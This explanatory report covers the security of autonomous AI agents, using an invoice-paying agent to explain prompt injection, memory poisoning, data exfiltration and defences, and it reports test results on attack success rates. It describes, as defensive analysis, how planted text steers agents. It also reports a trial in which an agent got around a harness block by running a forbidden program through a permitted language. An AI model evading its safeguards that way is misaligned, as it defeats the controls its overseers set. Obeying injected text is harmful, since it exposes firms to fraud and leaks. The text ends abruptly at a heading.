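# Autonomous AI systems: exposure to cyberattack and algorithmic bias, and whether disclosing their architecture makes them safer

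## What counts as an autonomous AI system, an attack on it, and disclosure of its architecture?

An autonomous AI system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Some of these systems are machines, such as driverless cars and warehouse robots. Many newer ones are software in which a language model reads a request, plans how to fulfil it, and carries out the plan by running code, searching files, sending messages or moving money. An attacker who can influence what such a system reads, or who learns how it works, may be able to steer what it does. These systems also make errors, some of which repeatedly affect the same groups of people. Lawmakers have begun to require developers to disclose parts of how they build AI systems. People disagree about whether disclosure helps defenders more than attackers.

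### Autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. On this view, autonomy is a design choice, separate from the system's capability. A very capable model has little autonomy if it must check with someone before every step. The paper also distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to act on an intention, which depends heavily on the system's tools. An agent that does thousands of sums unsupervised, with a calculator as its only tool, has high autonomy but low agency. A firm worried about security can therefore limit agency by removing tools, limit autonomy by requiring approvals, or do both.

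An AI agent is a system in which a model plans steps and acts through software tools or physical controls. It works in a loop in which the model proposes an action, the surrounding software performs it, and the model receives the result as input before proposing the next action. More elaborate agents also draw up plans, search stored documents and review their own output before finishing.

Suppose a firm hands its invoices to such an agent. Suppliers email their bills, and the agent reads each one, matches it against the purchase order and the supplier's record, and works out how much the firm owes and to which account. What happens next depends on the level of autonomy the firm has chosen:

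- Suggest only: the agent drafts a payment, and a clerk decides whether to make it and enters it at the bank by hand.
- Approve every payment: the agent prepares each payment and sends it once the clerk has clicked to approve.
- Approve large payments: the agent pays anything up to a limit, say €5,000, and asks the clerk about anything above it.
- Act alone: the agent pays every invoice it judges valid, and the clerk can read a log afterwards.

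All four could use the same model. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) use a similar four-step scale in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, from recommendations only to end-to-end execution with little or no human intervention. They stress that the steps describe the authority a system holds, not the ability of its model. Feng and colleagues have five steps, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their observer can only watch the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

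People ranked machines this way long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely, and cites SAE J3016, the standard levels of driving automation, as a scale that became a basis for regulation. A car that only warns its driver is like the invoice agent that only makes suggestions, and a driverless car is like the one that acts alone. A warehouse robot that stops for permission before lifting anything heavy would fall between them.

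Autonomy level numbers mean different things in different authors' scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such measures, describes scales based on the agent's task performance, the agent's role and the user's role. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses three levels of autonomy to distinguish agents that only reason, agents that also act, and agents that work in a network with other agents. It is safer to ask who approves which actions. Even then, the answer describes the system's design, which may not match how it is used. If a clerk approves every payment without reading it, the agent is in practice acting alone.

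### The layers of an agent's architecture

System architecture means the parts of an AI system and how they connect: the model's design, the software around it, its tools, its data flows and its safeguards. For an agent, these fall into four layers.

The model is the trained network. It consists of a design, which determines how the computation runs, and weights, which are the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has both can run the model.

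The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and permissions and carries out its actions. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) defines a harness as software that runs the loop, gives the model tools, manages what enters and leaves the model's context (the text it has in view at one time), and includes at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. That control matters a great deal for security because the model may ignore or misunderstand instructions. If the invoice agent is told never to pay more than €5,000 without asking, it may still do so unless code blocks the payment.

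Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, divide the harness more finely, into eight components. Two of these, sandboxing and the permission model, are easy to confuse. Sandboxing sets the technical boundary of what the agent's process can reach. An invoice agent's sandbox, for example, might include the ledger and the bank but not the payroll. The permission model sets which actions inside that boundary need someone's approval. A perfectly sandboxed invoice agent can still pay a fraudster, because its sandbox allows payments, and approval rules cannot restrain a process that has already broken out of its sandbox.

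The tools and data are whatever the agent reads from or acts on, such as the inbox, the supplier records and the bank's payment interface. Deployment is where and how the firm runs the system, including its servers, accounts, passwords, logs and updates.

An outsider's view differs a lot from layer to layer.

| Layer | In the invoice agent | What an outsider could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A language model rented from a provider | Everything in the weights, if the developer publishes them; otherwise whatever the developer documents and whatever repeated queries reveal |
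| Harness | Standing instructions, the €5,000 rule, notes on past suppliers | General features, from the product's manual; the firm's own settings only if they leak or someone coaxes the model into repeating them |
| Tools and data | Inbox, purchase orders, supplier records, payment interface | That the inbox exists, since suppliers write to it; perhaps the bank's technical documentation; not the records themselves |
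| Deployment | Servers, the agent's login at the bank, logs | Very little, apart from what the firm announces or a badly configured server exposes |

United Nations University argues that a deployed agent should be evaluated together with its tools, memory, permissions and recovery procedures, though much of the public argument about AI is about the model alone. RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* identifies common points of failure in every layer and says that most real failures start in the "glue code" that joins the parts, but RAND gives no count to support this. A duty to "disclose the architecture" could therefore refer to any row of the table. A fraudster trying to get a false invoice paid would learn much more from the approval rule than from the general design of the model.

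### What an attack is

An attack is a deliberate attempt to make a system do something its owner does not want, or to take something from it. An entry point is any point where an attacker can do either, and the attack surface is the set of all entry points. One obvious entry point for the invoice agent is its inbox, which anyone can write to.

Security engineers classify attacks by whether they target secrecy, integrity or availability. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference vocabulary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the same scheme but puts secrecy under "privacy". A competitor who wants the firm's supplier prices attacks secrecy. A fraudster who wants a payment sent to his own account attacks integrity, because he needs the agent to do its job wrongly. Someone who floods the inbox until the firm cannot pay its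 bills on time attacks availability. For systems that generate text or images, the vocabulary adds misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on what the system will produce. A prompt written to do this is called a jailbreak.

Prompt injection is text planted in material a model reads, which the model then follows as an instruction. It works because a language model receives instructions and data as one run of text, with nothing that reliably marks which is which. For example, an invoice might include small print, meant for the software and not the clerk, saying that the supplier's bank details have changed. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. They call the planted kind "indirect" to distinguish it from direct injection, where the attacker is the user.

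Data poisoning is the corruption of training data or stored memory so that a system later behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker may aim to worsen the model's performance generally, change its answer in a few chosen cases, or install a backdoor, a pattern that triggers behaviour chosen by the attacker whenever it appears. An attacker can poison memory without access to training. For example, an attacker can insert a false entry in the invoice agent's notes saying that a certain supplier needs no purchase order, and the entry can remain there for weeks before a matching invoice arrives.

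An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model misreads it. The classic cases come from computer vision, where altered images have led systems to read stop signs as speed-limit signs. For the invoice agent, it could be a scanned bill that looks normal to a clerk but has faint marks that make the model misread an amount.

An attacker can steal a model by breaking in and copying the weights, or by extraction. In extraction, the attacker sends the model many queries and uses the answers to reconstruct details of it or to build a substitute that performs about as well. Vassilev and colleagues point out that extraction is often a step towards other attacks, since attackers who hold a copy can study it for as long as they like. A transfer attack is one built on a substitute and then used against the real target.

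Many attacks on AI systems involve none of this. For example, using a stolen password to log in to an agent's bank account is an ordinary break-in, and it can do just as much harm.

Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of tasks, in which an attack reaches its goal. The rate can change greatly depending on which is counted. If a fraudster sends ten versions of the same false invoice and one is paid, the success rate is 10% by attempt but 100% by task.

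### What the attacker knows

An attacker with black-box access sees only the system's inputs and outputs. A supplier who sends invoices and notes which ones the firm pays has this kind of access. Vassilev and colleagues define white-box access as full knowledge of the system, including its training data, model architecture and defences. Gray-box access covers everything in between. For agents, Shahriar and colleagues give the system prompt (the standing instructions) and the tool descriptions as typical gray-box knowledge. A former clerk who remembers the €5,000 limit has some of this knowledge.

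These labels suit a single model better than a whole agent. If the firm builds on a model with published weights but keeps its harness private, an attacker has white-box access to the model and nearly black-box access to everything else. It therefore helps to assess the attacker's knowledge of each layer separately.

Knowledge is also different from capability. Someone who knows the limit can't exploit it without a way to get an invoice into the inbox, while a supplier can send invoices without knowing anything about the agent. Disclosure changes what attackers know, and affects what they can do only indirectly, by showing them where their existing access is worth using. Relying on a secret design to keep a system safe is called security by obscurity, usually as a criticism. Testers often assume white-box access even when the design is secret, because they want to know how the system holds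 up in the worst case.

### Bias, accidental and exploited

Algorithmic bias is systematic error or unequal treatment that correlates with group membership or an irrelevant feature of the input. For example, the invoice agent might hold back bills from suppliers with foreign names more often than other bills, or check bills less closely when they use the layout of a well-known accounting program. Random mistakes, however many, are not bias because they don't correlate with either.

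Algorithmic bias can cause harm without anyone intending it. If the agent learned from past records in which clerks queried foreign suppliers more often, it may do the same and harm those suppliers. Vassilev and colleagues leave out of their account of attacks any flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures outside adversarial use. The same flaw becomes a security matter once somebody exploits it. A fraudster who notices that the agent is lenient towards one layout will send his false invoices in that layout. An attacker may also create the bias by poisoning the data the agent learns from. An accidental bias and a planted one can look the same to the supplier, or to an auditor who finds a skewed error rate, but the error is a security matter only if an adversary caused it or depends on it.

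### Disclosure, and to whom

Mandated disclosure is a legal duty to give information about a system to the public, a regulator, an auditor or a customer. These recipients differ in what they can do with the information and how widely it spreads afterwards.

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) treats disclosure to the public as the gold standard when a system makes decisions on the public's behalf. It also describes narrower options, in which an independent auditor examines trade secrets and publishes only conclusions, or a court restricts material to the opposing side's lawyers and experts under a protective order. The gold standard is based on accountability and does not settle what is best for security, because disclosure to the public also reaches attackers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which covers systems that companies use internally, proposes "targeted transparency".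 Staff who work with a system would receive selected information, and a government agency would receive much more, including tests for dangerous capabilities. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) proposes sharing demographic data only with auditors and agencies.

Using the word "transparency" without saying who receives the information blurs these distinctions. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) defines transparency as a relation between the information a particular role needs and the answers a system can provide. It warns that treating transparency as a property of the system alone produces token disclosures that serve no purpose. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), on public registers of government algorithms, similarly argues that designing a disclosure means deciding what to show, to whom, how and for what purpose.

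Whether disclosing the invoice agent's approval limit makes the agent safer depends on who is told. If a vendor sells the agent with the limit set at €5,000 and publishes that figure, most readers gain nothing and a fraudster learns to bill €4,900. If the vendor tells its customers, each firm can choose a different limit. An auditor who knows the figure can test whether the limit still holds when someone splits a large bill into small ones. A regulator can compare it with other vendors' limits and, if the law allows, order a change.

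The amount of detail can also vary with the recipient. Gertler and colleagues propose a standard description of the harness whose public version need not contain source code or private prompts, provided the developer keeps the originals for authorised checking. They also propose that the developer record changes, because an agent's tools and permissions can change after release, sometimes in the middle of a task, leaving the published description out of date. Feng and colleagues suggest a less detailed disclosure, a certificate from an independent body stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. This would give other developers useful information about the agent while keeping most of its design private.

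Disclosing a flaw is different from disclosing a design. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the maker first, and tells the public only after the maker has had time to fix it. For example, an auditor who discovers that split bills get past the limit would tell the vendor, wait for the repair, and then publish.

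## How does greater autonomy give an attacker more to attack?

An agent with more autonomy usually acts on more outside material, has more tools, and does more before anyone checks its work. These changes tend to come together because a firm that wants an agent to work alone has to give it the access it needs. A firm can still make them separately, for instance by giving memory to an agent that only makes suggestions. Moving the invoice agent up the four levels of autonomy shows what each addition gives an attacker.

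### From drafting payments to making them

Even an agent that only suggests payments can be attacked, because it reads whatever suppliers send. A fraudster can plant instructions in an invoice and get the agent to draft a payment to the wrong account. The clerk still has to enter the payment at the bank by hand, and has a fair chance of noticing that the account number differs from the one on file. This kind of attack, called prompt injection, also works on chatbots. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, notes that prompt injection is older than agents, and that agents make it more serious because a successful attack can now end in an action.

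At the next level, where the clerk approves every payment, the agent holds a bank login and can use a tool with side effects, meaning one that changes something outside the agent. RAND lists internal tools that accept any command a model generates among the common failures of AI systems. The payment interface could easily be such a tool, since it pays once it has checked that the login is valid. The clerk's approval is then the only barrier, and it is weaker than typing the payment by hand, because the clerk may see only the agent's summary of the invoice, and an attacker who has steered the agent may have steered the summary too. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) describes this as a general danger of software that explains its own actions, because the explanation can be fluent but have little to do with what produced the action, and reviewers may accept it in place of evidence.

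If the agent can pay small bills by itself, most invoices no longer need the clerk's approval. The agent also has a reason to keep notes, because it no longer asks the clerk about things like a supplier's change of bank. An attacker can poison these notes by planting a false one in an email, then exploit it with a later invoice. A filter that examines each message separately may pass both. The Frontier Model Forum adds that an agent can go on acting on a false note long after its source has gone, which would also make the cause hard to trace.

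When the agent acts alone, the clerk learns of a bad payment from the log and can only try to get the money back. The firm will also want the agent to handle the awkward cases the clerk used to handle, so it may connect the agent to other companies' software, such as a service that looks up tax numbers or a tool that reads scanned bills. The Frontier Model Forum explains that a compromised tool can run malicious code, as any compromised program can, and can also return text containing an injection, which goes straight into the model's context. An agent can inherit such weaknesses without its developer knowing.

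The firm might then add a second agent that raises purchase orders from staff requests. The invoice agent checks each bill against a purchase order, which works only if a fraudster can't create the order too. If he can inject instructions into the purchasing agent, he can make it raise an order that matches his invoice, and both agents will appear to have followed their rules. Zhang and colleagues describe how actions that look harmless individually can combine to do severe damage. They also argue that repairing single agents cannot remove the risks of a network, where harmful instructions can spread from agent to agent.

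Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, rate the security risk of five levels of autonomy. A system that gives one fixed answer to one request gets "minimal risk", and a system that plans, acts and learns continuously gets "very high risk". These ratings are their judgement, not measurements. The higher levels add tools and planning as well as independence, so the scale can't isolate the effect of autonomy.

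### Why the agent obeys the invoice

Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separate channel. As the software developer Simon Willison writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), quoted in ArnoldIT's *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025), everything "gets glued together into a sequence of tokens", the small units of text that a model processes. The harness can label one part as the firm's instructions and another as a supplier's document, but the labels are tokens in the same sequence, and whether the model follows them depends on its training.

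Some developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which teaches the model how to behave when the firm's standing instructions conflict with text from a third party. Others alter outside text so that the model can recognise where it came from, or run a classifier, a second model that looks for injections. The Frontier Model Forum calls controls such as classifiers probabilistic, meaning that they reduce an attacker's success rate but can't guarantee to stop any given attempt.

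Even perfect labels wouldn't fully protect the invoice agent, because it has to let invoices influence what it does, and an invoice requests money and names the account to pay. An honest supplier and a fraudster could use exactly the same words to say that the supplier has changed banks, so reading the invoice more closely won't tell them apart. A careful clerk phones the supplier on a number from the firm's own files, which the sender of the invoice doesn't control. The agent needs a similar outside check.

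In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that misuses its legitimate authority on someone else's behalf. The textbook example is a compiler (a program that translates source code) that has permission to write to a billing file. A user who has no access to that file asks the compiler to save its output under the file's name, and the compiler overwrites the bills. The user didn't have to break into anything, because the compiler used its own permission without checking whether the user was allowed to change the file.

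The invoice agent can fail in the same way. The fraudster has no login at the bank, but the agent does, so the bank receives a correctly formatted payment order from the right customer. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. Security teams therefore have to verify whom an agent is acting for. Stronger passwords wouldn't help, because the fraudster hasn't stolen the agent's password.

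Dykstra argues that delegating to software is different from delegating to a clerk, though clerks can also be confused deputies and invoice fraud predates AI agents. Anyone who can influence an agent's inputs can steer it, which takes less effort than deceiving an employee and is less familiar to defenders. Employees also tend to say when they are unsure, while current models sound about equally confident whether or not they have good grounds. Finally, a text that works on one copy of an agent may well work on every copy that firms have set up the same way, whereas a story that fools one clerk may not fool the next.

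### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has all three. Suppose a competitor wants a firm's supplier prices and sends it an invoice containing hidden instructions. The firm's agent follows them, looking up the prices and including them in its reply. The firm wants its agent to read invoices, consult prices and answer suppliers, so no single step looks strange.

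An agent can leak data just by opening a web address. The Frontier Model Forum describes attacks in which the address contains the stolen text, so the website's owner receives it as part of the request. Some developers now prevent agents from automatically opening addresses that aren't already publicly indexed.

Removing any one of the three capabilities stops this kind of theft. For an agent that manages email, the Frontier Model Forum suggests accepting messages only from trusted senders, limiting which parts of the inbox the agent can reach, or allowing it to write only to approved recipients. Each measure only partly removes a capability, so it can leave gaps. If the invoice agent may write only to suppliers, a competitor who is also a supplier can still receive the prices.

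More autonomy often gives an agent the capability an attacker still needs. An agent that only shows drafts to a clerk and has no internet access holds private data and reads untrusted content, but it cannot send anything out. It gains that ability when the firm lets it answer suppliers directly.

The trifecta is a test for the risk of data theft, so an agent can pass it and still lose money to fraud. A fraudster needs the agent to read his invoice and control a payment tool, but not to reveal any secrets.

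### How small chances add up

Let *p* be the chance that one untrusted item leads to a successful attack, and *n* the number of items the agent reads. Each item does no harm with probability 1 − *p*. If the items are independent, all *n* do no harm with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, a reviewer who stops 80% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed cuts the chance of a successful attack to 0.2% per item.

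| Items read | Chance of at least one success, no reviewer | With the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 2% |
| 50 | 39% | 10% |
| 200 | 87% | 33% |

The reviewer greatly reduces the risk, but growth in volume can cancel the reduction. Fifty items with the reviewer carry about the same risk as ten without. If the firm automates more of its work and the agent reads 250 items, the chance returns to 39%. This assumes the reviewer stays as careful as before, which is optimistic because people with five times as much to approve usually spend less time on each item. The Frontier Model Forum warns that some users passively click through approvals, which can create an illusion of oversight.

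The value of *p* depends on the inbox as well as the model. A 1% chance could mean that one invoice in ten contains an injection and one injection in ten works. A firm that accepts bills only from a few established suppliers would have a lower *p* than one with a public email address, even if both used the same agent.

Independence is a strong assumption, and when it fails the formula's result can be too high or too low. If a fraudster sends the same text fifty times to the same model, the attempts will tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case the chance of at least one success stays at 1% however many he sends, but a success then means fifty bad payments. The formula overstates the chance of a first loss and doesn't show how large the loss could be. If an attacker learns from failure, a calculation based on the first attempt gives too low a chance of success. A supplier, for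 example, can see which of his invoices the firm pays and reword the next one, so *p* rises with each attempt. Reviewers' mistakes can also repeat, since a disguise that fools a clerk once will probably fool the same clerk again.

The percentages in the table are therefore accurate only to the extent that the assumption holds. But whether or not the items are independent, reading an additional one can't reduce the chance that at least one attack has succeeded.

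### Chance of compromise and size of damage

The formula gives the chance of a compromise, and the agent's permissions largely determine the loss. With fifty invoices at *p* = 1%, the firm should expect an average of 0.5 successful attacks. If the agent can pay at most €5,000 at a time, and each successful attack takes one payment of that size, the expected loss is €2,500. If the limit is €200,000, the expected loss is €100,000. The chance of compromise is 39% in both cases. The Frontier Model Forum similarly notes that an injection that does little inside a tight sandbox could leak data or change systems if the agent has broad access to files and stored passwords.

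One objection to emphasizing autonomy is that permissions matter more. An agent that sorts public web pages into folders poses little danger even if it runs unsupervised for a year, while one that holds an administrator's password is dangerous even if it asks before most steps. This is consistent with RAND's view that risk depends on how a system is built and what it connects to, not only on what its model can do. In the invented example above, removing the reviewer multiplies the expected loss by five, while raising the payment limit from €5,000 to €200,000 multiplies it by forty. The firm can also set a payment limit exactly, but it can only estimate how often an injection will work.

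The objection is right about where a firm should start, but it doesn't show that autonomy is unimportant, partly because autonomy and permissions overlap. Removing the need for a clerk's approval to pay widens the agent's permissions. Greater autonomy also requires more access. The suggest-only agent had no bank login for anyone to misuse, but an agent that makes payments needs one. And an unsupervised agent can repeat a mistake for longer. In one night, it could make fifty payments of €4,900, each within the limit, for a total of €245,000.

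Expert opinion addresses this question but doesn't settle it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used a Delphi study, in which participants see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and can then revise their own, and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses).

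The experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if organisations and governments carry on as they are. With practical, cost-effective countermeasures, they still put it at 5% or more for every risk. The 24 included attacks on AI systems and the risk from interacting agents, but neither was among the five with the highest expected severity. The use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks was among those five, with a 21% chance of catastrophe, but this is a separate risk from attacks on the AI system itself. The experts considered finance highly vulnerable to attacks on AI systems, which is at least relevant to an agent that pays bills.

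In written comments, one expert blamed a flaw in the models, which process every prompt the same way whoever it comes from, and expected external guardrails to keep failing sometimes. This expert also worried about linking opaque systems together while granting them more permissions. Another argued that the vulnerability lies in the surrounding system, and that whoever deploys that system should be responsible for securing it. The ratings don't show which view is right, because the experts never compared more autonomous systems with less autonomous ones. Saeri and colleagues also caution that their participants were specialists in AI risk, who may be unusually worried about it, and not forecasters with a record of accuracy.

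### Whether autonomy also helps the defence

Defenders also gain from software that works quickly and without supervision. Lazer and colleagues describe defensive agents that monitor networks continuously, connect signals from different machines and begin to contain an attack in near real time. They put the worldwide shortage of security staff at almost four million people, so without automation many organisations may respond slowly or not at all.

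Faster patching is one of the clearer benefits. A coding agent that can find a flaw and write a repair in minutes gives attackers less time to exploit it. For the invoice agent, this would help with ordinary bugs in the payment software or the tool that reads scans. It would help much less with prompt injection, which exploits the way the model reads text and has no comparable repair. Dykstra adds that speed leaves less time for understanding, so a patch can go out before anyone has examined its assumptions.

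Automation also avoids reviewer fatigue. A clerk who has approved 199 genuine payments may not study the 200th, while a program applies the same check every time. For simple checks, such as comparing an account number with the supplier's record, a few lines of ordinary code will probably do better than a clerk or a language model. Checks that need judgement are harder to automate safely. If the firm uses a second language model to review the same invoice, the planted text can influence that model as well. The same text may mislead both models if they are copies of each other, and an 80% catch rate measured on other attacks would be weak evidence that the reviewer would catch this one.

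Attackers can also target defensive agents. One of Dykstra's examples is an agent that detects suspicious activity and changes firewall rules or staff access. Such an agent relies on logs and alerts, which contain traces of the attacker's actions and sometimes text the attacker chose. An attacker who can use these to steer the agent may be able to make it lock out the firm's own staff, which is an attack on availability.

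Lazer and colleagues report a proposal to give each defensive agent a single stage of the work, so that it can take fewer actions. This seems a sensible compromise, because autonomy is easiest to justify for defensive actions that are narrow and easy to undo, such as isolating one laptop for an hour. It is unclear how much autonomy reduces successful attacks overall, since neither Dykstra's argument nor the survey's account of defensive uses is based on a comparison of breaches at organisations with more and less autonomous defences.

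### Designs that limit exposure

Because detection is still unreliable, the Frontier Model Forum recommends adding controls outside the agent's reasoning, where text in the model's context cannot override them. Each control makes the agent less useful in some way.

The oldest of these defences is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. The bank could accept payments from the invoice agent only to accounts already in the supplier records, and only up to a daily total. An injected invoice could still cause a wrong payment, but not to a new account. However, new suppliers, and honest suppliers who change banks, would have to wait for a clerk. A stricter version grants each permission when a task needs it and withdraws it as soon as the task ends. The Frontier Model Forum considers this promising but notes that it suits recurring tasks badly, and these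 are a large part of what people want agents for.

CaMeL is a design that separates planning from untrusted data. As the Frontier Model Forum describes it, the system converts the user's command into a program in a restricted language similar to Python. A purpose-built interpreter then runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and enforces security rules as it goes. For the invoice agent, it might work like this:

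1. The clerk asks the agent to pay this week's valid invoices.
2. The system turns the request into a program: read each invoice, find the matching purchase order, look up the supplier's account, and pay the amount owed.
3. The interpreter runs the program and labels the amount as coming from the invoice and the account number as coming from the supplier records.
4. Before each payment it applies a rule, for instance that the account number must come from the supplier records.

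A sentence in an invoice can't add a step to this program or replace the account number, even if it would persuade a model. The interpreter enforces the rule in code and doesn't have to detect the attack, which is why the Frontier Model Forum calls the guarantee deterministic.

The guarantee covers only the rules that someone has written. If the rules let the amount come from the invoice, a supplier can still inflate it, and the firm needs to check the invoice against the purchase order to catch this. Fixing the plan in advance also makes the agent less flexible. A request such as "deal with whatever this supplier is asking for" can't be planned in advance, because the right steps depend on the content of the untrusted message. The firm would have to rule out such requests, ask the clerk to approve a new plan, or give up some of the protection.

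Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test, which a firm can apply before it builds anything. In the wording that Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session, until researchers can make the detection and refusal of prompt injection reliable:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
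- it can change state or communicate externally

Meta's list resembles Willison's trifecta, but its "change state" property also covers payments, deletions and other actions that do damage without sending any data out. Meta's example is an email assistant that reads new messages from anyone, searches the existing inbox and sends replies. It has all three properties, and so does an invoice agent that acts alone.

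An agent with only two of the properties can still do some harm. For example, an agent with no private data that reads public comments and posts replies could spread an attacker's message. The diagram that accompanies the rule labels every pair "Safe", which is too strong, because the written rule is meant only to avoid the most serious consequences of prompt injection. The phrase "within a session" can also mislead if the agent has memory. If the agent took a note from a supplier's email last month, that note is still untrustworthy input when the agent reads it today, even if today's session includes no new email.

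Meta's framework calls for supervision, such as a person's approval, when an agent needs all three properties, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*. For the invoice agent, that means going back to a clerk who approves payments. To keep the clerk's workload manageable, the firm could require approval only for new accounts and unusual amounts, and have code block any other payment that doesn't match the supplier records. But routine payments would then go through without a person's approval, and the firm would be relying on the code and records to be right.

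## How often do attacks on autonomous systems succeed in tests?

Success rates in published tests of prompt injection range from zero to more than 95%. Some of that range reflects differences between models, but much of it comes from test conditions: how many tries the attacker gets, whether the attacker can revise a failed attack, what the agent has permission to do, and whether the developer's extra safeguards are running.

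### Scoring the hijack and the user's task

A useful test measures whether an agent does its job as well as whether it can be hijacked, because an agent that refuses every task can't be hijacked. AgentDojo, a standard benchmark from 2024, runs agents in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking software. In each attacked run, the user gives the agent one task and the attacker plants an instruction to do another. According to the comparison of benchmarks in *SIR* (2026), a program then inspects the final state of the simulated software. It scores the two tasks separately. Such a test of the invoice agent would have four possible outcomes.

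| | Fraudster not paid | Fraudster paid |
|---|---|---|
| **Genuine bill paid** | The agent ignored the injection | The agent did both jobs, and the clerk may notice nothing |
| **Genuine bill not paid** | The agent stopped or refused | The agent did only the attacker's job |

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines three scores from these outcomes. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in the right-hand column. Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in the top row. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.

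A defence that blocks attacks can also make an agent worse at its task. He et al. tested PromptGuard, a filter that discards any document it flags. The agent they used was built on Qwen3-4B, a small model whose weights anyone can download. Against one fixed attack, the filter cut the attack success rate from 46.19% to 0.24%. But the agent finished the user's task in only 16.19% of runs, compared with 31.90% without the defence, because the filter discarded data the agent needed along with the injection.

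A high utility score can also include runs in which the attack succeeded. With a different defence, a larger Qwen model finished 92.5% of user tasks under attack while 30% of the attacks succeeded, so in at least 22.5% of runs it completed both the user's task and the attacker's. *SIR* scores this combination separately, unlike AgentDojo.

The same experiments included CaMeL, the design described earlier that fixes the agent's plan before it reads untrusted data. On Qwen3-4B, CaMeL reduced the average success rate of five fixed attacks from 33.29% to 1.71%. Utility under attack also fell, from 44.48% to 37.05%, perhaps because the plan is inflexible.

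### Removing the approval step

The most direct way to test whether autonomy increases risk is to keep the model the same and change how much it may do unsupervised. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with coding agents in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*. They ran one model, GLM-5.2, in six harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and gave it programming tasks in which project files, tool descriptions or stored records contained misleading instructions. They switched one security setting on or off while holding the others fixed, and ran 2,500 trials in all.

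After each trial, programs checked whether particular harms had occurred, such as a deleted backup or a leaked credential, and whether each part of the legitimate work was done. The attack success rate here is the share of harm checks that were positive, so one trial can contribute several successes.

When a reviewer considered the agents' requests for permission, 29.2% of the possible harms occurred, compared with 95.6% when the harness approved every request automatically. The agents also passed more of the checks on the legitimate task without the reviewer, 95.4% instead of 77.1%.

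The reviewer therefore prevented about 70% of the harms, close to the 80% assumed for the clerk in the earlier illustration. But the results varied widely between harnesses. In Codex CLI the reviewer made little difference, and 81.7% of the harms still occurred. In Qwen Code it prevented all of them, but the agent passed only half of the checks on its legitimate work. Gemini CLI had the best combination: only 3.3% of the harms occurred and the agent passed 94.6% of the legitimate checks, so review can be effective without stopping legitimate work.

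This is good evidence that removing approvals can make the same model much easier to exploit, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The comparison used only two tasks, and one of them supplied five of the six harm checks. The reviewer was a second language model, Qwen3.8-27B. A person might recognise attacks it missed, or get tired and approve ones it caught.

Zhu and colleagues tested restrictions on permissions in the same way.

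| Restriction | Harms without it | Harms with it | Legitimate checks passed without it | Legitimate checks passed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network access, or approved sites only | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| List of permitted commands | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| Limits on which files the agent may use | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
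| Limits on external tools | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| Filter for injected text (one harness) | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% |

Each restriction was tested on different tasks and attacks, so the table can't show which is best. How much a restriction interferes with the agent's work depends on whether the task and the attack need the same permission. Cutting off the network blocked nearly every attack, but some tasks required the agent to download software. Forbidding certain commands improved the work, because some attacks would have spoiled the files the user wanted.

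Agents could also get around some restrictions. In one trial, Qwen Code blocked the agent from running an unauthorised program, but the agent ran it through a permitted programming language. The filter had little effect because it looked for explicit signs of injection, while many of the attacks resembled ordinary steps in the job.

Users often have to turn these protections on themselves. Zhu and colleagues checked 40 coding harnesses for ten security settings and confirmed 205 cases in which a harness had one of the settings. In 109 of those cases, the setting was off by default. Those 109 include automatic approval, which was usually off by default and is safer that way.

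### The same model in a different harness

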